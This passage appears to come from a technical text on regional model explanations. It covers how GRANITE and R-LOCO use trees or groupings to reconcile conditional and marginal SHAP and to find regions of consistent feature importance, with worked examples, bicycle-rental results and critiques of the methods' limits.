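Transformation trees can be used to find regions that reduce dependence between features instead of interactions. *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2023) uses them to predict one feature's distribution from the other features. Inside each final region, that feature should be independent of the others, so marginal and conditional sampling should give the same distribution. The trees can remove the dependence completely if the feature's distribution changes abruptly. In one of the paper's examples, $x_1$ follows one distribution when $x_2$ is below 0.5 and another when it is above, so a single split removes all the dependence.

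Gradual dependence is harder to remove. When Molnar and colleagues applied an ordinary regression tree to two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the features remained correlated within the regions. Cutting one of these features into strips one standard deviation wide leaves a correlation of about 0.5 in each strip. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 requires strips 0.17 standard deviations wide, or about 24 strips between −2 and 2 standard deviations.

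### GRANITE's measure of disagreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, bring these methods into one framework. They build on the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues. Two explanations that measure the same thing, such as a single prediction or the model's error over a dataset, disagree if they differ because of the filling-in rule or the treatment of interactions. The disagreement in a region $\Omega$ is

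$$\mathcal{R}_\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_i^{(1)}(x) - \phi_i^{(2)}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ can be the absolute value or the square. Both explanations take their replacement values only from $\Omega$.

If the two explanations differ only in how they treat interactions, the gap between them is a weighted sum of interaction terms. If they differ only in sampling, the gap depends on a density ratio. Let $x_S$ be the kept features and $x_{\bar S}$ the missing ones, and define

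$$w(x_{\bar S}) = \frac{p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)}{p(x_{\bar S})}.$$

Averaging $f$ over conditional draws is the same as averaging $w f$ over marginal draws. The conditional value function therefore exceeds the marginal one by

$$\delta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w(X_{\bar S}) - 1)\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

with $X_{\bar S}$ drawn marginally. Shapley values are additive across value functions, so the difference between the conditional and marginal Shapley values is the Shapley value of $\delta$.

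In the loan model, when the applicant's debt of 2 is known, a marginal draw with an income of 1 gets a weight of 1.9, and one with an income of −2 gets a weight of 0.02. These weights raise the value from −4 to 1, so $\delta(2) = 5$. Similarly, $\delta(1) = -0.5$, and $\delta$ is zero when both features are known or neither is. The Shapley value of income in this game is $\tfrac12(-0.5) - \tfrac12(5) = -2.75$, which equals its conditional score of 1 minus its marginal score of 3.75.

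In the small box around the average, $w$ stays between about 0.91 and 1.09, so little of the gap remains. If one feature is an exact copy of another continuous feature, the density ratio doesn't exist, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Growing the tree

GRANITE searches for regions with a decision tree:

1. Take about 1,000 cases. For every feature and every pair of cases, record the model's output for one case with that feature's value taken from the other.
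2. Cut each feature's range into 40 bins and consider each border between bins as a possible split.
3. For each possible split, compute both explanations on either side, using only cases from that side, and add up the two disagreements.
4. Keep the best split and repeat the search on each side. Stop at the maximum depth, when a region has fewer than 40 cases, or when its disagreement falls below 0.05.
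5. Work back up the tree and undo any splits that reduce the disagreement by less than 0.05 for each region they add.

With ten features, the first step requires ten million model outputs, but the search requires no further ones. To save computation, the method compares only pure effects, in which the feature becomes known first, and full effects, in which it becomes known last. For conditional sampling, it averages over cases in the same bin or the same leaf of an auxiliary tree, so it still has to estimate a conditional distribution.

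Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the method with

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

$X_1$ is standard normal, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$ and variance 1, and the other features are independent.

The pure effect of $X_1$ is zero, because $3x_1X_2$ averages to zero over the two values of $X_2$. Its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Splitting on $X_2$ makes the two effects equal, at $3x_1$ where $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $X_2 = -1$.

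For $X_4$, the gap comes from its dependence on $X_3$. The pure effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$ under marginal sampling and $2x_4 + \mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid x_4]$ under conditional sampling. By Bayes' rule, the extra term is $\tanh(x_4)$, which is 0.76 at $x_4 = 1$. Splitting on $X_3$ makes it constant in each region, so it no longer depends on $X_4$ and the extra term disappears. Splitting on both $X_2$ and $X_3$ gives four regions. Within each region, the function is additive and the features are independent.

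### Results on bicycle rentals

Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals with ten features, such as hour, temperature and whether it was a working day. They trained three kinds of model, found the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. The table shows the remaining disagreement as a percentage of the disagreement without splits, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. Trees of depth 3 have at most eight regions.

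| Gap | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Boosted trees | 30 ± 1.6 | 12 ± 1.2 | 4 ± 0.7 |
| Interactions | Neural network | 26 ± 2.9 | 10 ± 1.0 | 3 ± 0.6 |
| Interactions | Random forest | 30 ± 1.7 | 11 ± 1.5 | 4 ± 0.7 |
| Conditional or marginal sampling | Boosted trees | 36 ± 3.7 | 16 ± 4.7 | 11 ± 2.6 |
| Conditional or marginal sampling | Neural network | 37 ± 5.4 | 15 ± 3.1 | 11 ± 4.6 |
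| Conditional or marginal sampling | Random forest | 37 ± 4.6 | 18 ± 3.7 | 16 ± 4.0 |

To find regions for interactions in the boosted trees, the method split mainly on working day and hour. This makes sense because predicted rentals peak during the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that one average curve for the hour would hide. To bring the conditional and marginal curves together, the method split on hour and temperature instead.

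If the percentages are based on squared gaps, as in REPID and GADGET, the typical gap is still a third of its original size when 11% remains, and a fifth when 4% remains. The sampling rows also cover only effect curves, in which one feature is known and the other nine are missing. Shapley values for ten features use over a thousand subsets, so close curves don't guarantee that conditional and marginal SHAP scores would be equally close.

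### R-LOCO's groups of similar importance

Amoukou and Brunel instead use regions to find cases for which the same features matter, whether or not other explanation methods agree there. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures a feature's importance by how much the prediction error rises when one trains a model without that feature.

R-LOCO trains one model on all features and one model without each feature. For every case, it records how much the error increases without each feature, then groups cases with similar increases. It assigns a new input to the group whose members are closest to it in feature values, and scores each feature by the group's average error increase. As printed, the assignment rule compares sums of distances, not averages, so it could assign an input to a small distant group instead of a large nearby one.

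In the two-regime model, cases on one side of the switch have large error increases for one pair of features and none for the other pair. This pattern is reversed on the other side, so the lists separate the regimes well. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one linear piece of a model, its scores for features that do not define the pieces' borders depend only on that piece. If some members belong to another piece, the error grows with their share of the group.

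The test described earlier, in which a method has to pick out the features that a function uses at each input, covered three functions. The table gives the percentage that each method got right.

| Method | Linear rules | Nonlinear rules | Rules with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO, grouping by feature values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
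| LOCO over the whole dataset | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |

R-LOCO's results are good for the first two functions, and the second row shows that most of its errors come from imperfect grouping. The comparison with SHAP is less reliable, because the estimation or ranking problems that probably lowered SHAP's score on the linear rules seem to affect the nonlinear rules too. Three of the six features in the nonlinear rules are in use at any input, so choosing at random among the six would be right 50% of the time, while SHAP was reportedly right 30% of the time. The test also favours methods that average over a region, because a feature in use can correctly have a SHAP score close to zero when its value is near its mean, and the test counts this as a miss.

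On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the prediction error rose. R-LOCO did best on diabetes data. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but FD-Trees did slightly better when more were set to zero. The test and R-LOCO's scores both measure prediction error, whereas SHAP's scores describe the model's output. On the housing data, R-LOCO took 34 seconds to train and 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME.

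R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it can be used when the model being explained can't be run on new inputs. However, its scores describe the new models it trains rather than the original model. If two features are near-duplicates, leaving out either one hardly raises the error, so both score close to zero. The scores also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

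This lack of direction can hide regimes. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function that returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive or zero and $-x_2$ otherwise. Both error increases equal $x_2^2$ in either regime, so the groups can't separate the regimes. Adding the signed errors to the list, as they propose, doesn't help, although they write that it makes the regimes easy to distinguish. Both signed errors equal the output $f$ and both squared errors equal $f^2$, so the list depends only on the output. An output of 0.5 gives the same list whether it comes from $x_2 = 0.5$ in the first regime or $x_2 = -0.5$ in the second.

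### Smooth effects and borders

Trees suit models whose behaviour changes abruptly, but they can need many regions when an interaction is smooth. An example is the product $x_1x_2$, with both features independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Cutting the square into $K$ equal rectangles reduces the typical size of the interaction to $1/K$ of its original value, however one divides the cuts between the features. Eight regions leave 12.5%, and reducing it to 5% takes 20 regions, each with its own set of effect curves.

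Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. On simulated data from a robot arm with eight joint angles, their method returned eight regions with eight curves each, 64 in total. They suggest letting the explanation include pairs of features, so that the tree has to remove only interactions among three or more. They tried this on a function that equals $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ when $x_3$ is positive or zero and $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ otherwise. A single split at $x_3 = 0$ was enough. Removing the two products as well would have taken many more splits.

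Explanations can also jump at the border between two regions. If a tree splits the product $x_1x_2$ at $x_2 = 0$, the average effect of $x_1$ has a slope of −0.5 on one side and 0.5 on the other. Two inputs with $x_2$ equal to −0.01 and 0.01 would get these two slopes, although the model's actual slopes for them are −0.01 and 0.01. LIME's bins cause similar jumps.

A jump is correct if the model itself switches there, but the tree can still put the border in the wrong place. In the FD-Trees example, the estimated threshold of 0.02 puts 1% of inputs in the wrong region. Explaining an input again with a tree grown from a different sample of the data would show whether the input's region is stable.

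### What agreement leaves open

Laberge and colleagues argue that SHAP and related methods are trustworthy only when they agree. Agreement within a region shows that the choice among those methods makes little difference there, but it can be trivial. In a region with only one case, the replacement values equal the original ones, so every feature scores zero under every method. Minimum region sizes and penalties for extra regions prevent this extreme, but the scores still change as regions shrink.

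GRANITE's example function shows how much. Suppose all four features equal 1, so that the output is 6.

| Cases used for comparison | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, marginal Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All cases, conditional Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Cases with $X_2 = X_3 = 1$, either rule | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

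In the last row, marginal and conditional sampling agree exactly, but $X_4$ no longer gets any credit. The average of $X_4$ in that region is 1, so this input's $X_4$ is no longer unusual. The regional scores show only how the input differs from a quarter of the data, so they don't fully explain why the output is 6 when the overall average is 0.

The features that define the regions also lose importance within them. In the bicycle data, the day of the week and the holiday calendar together determine whether a day is a working day. Marginal permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across all cases, ranked working day second among the ten features. The conditional version gave it no importance, because the other two features already contain its information. Within GRANITE's regions, both measures gave it no importance. Herbinger and colleagues note that working day still matters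 globally, since the tree splits on it. A manager would therefore have to read the splits as well as the scores to learn whether the model treats working days differently.
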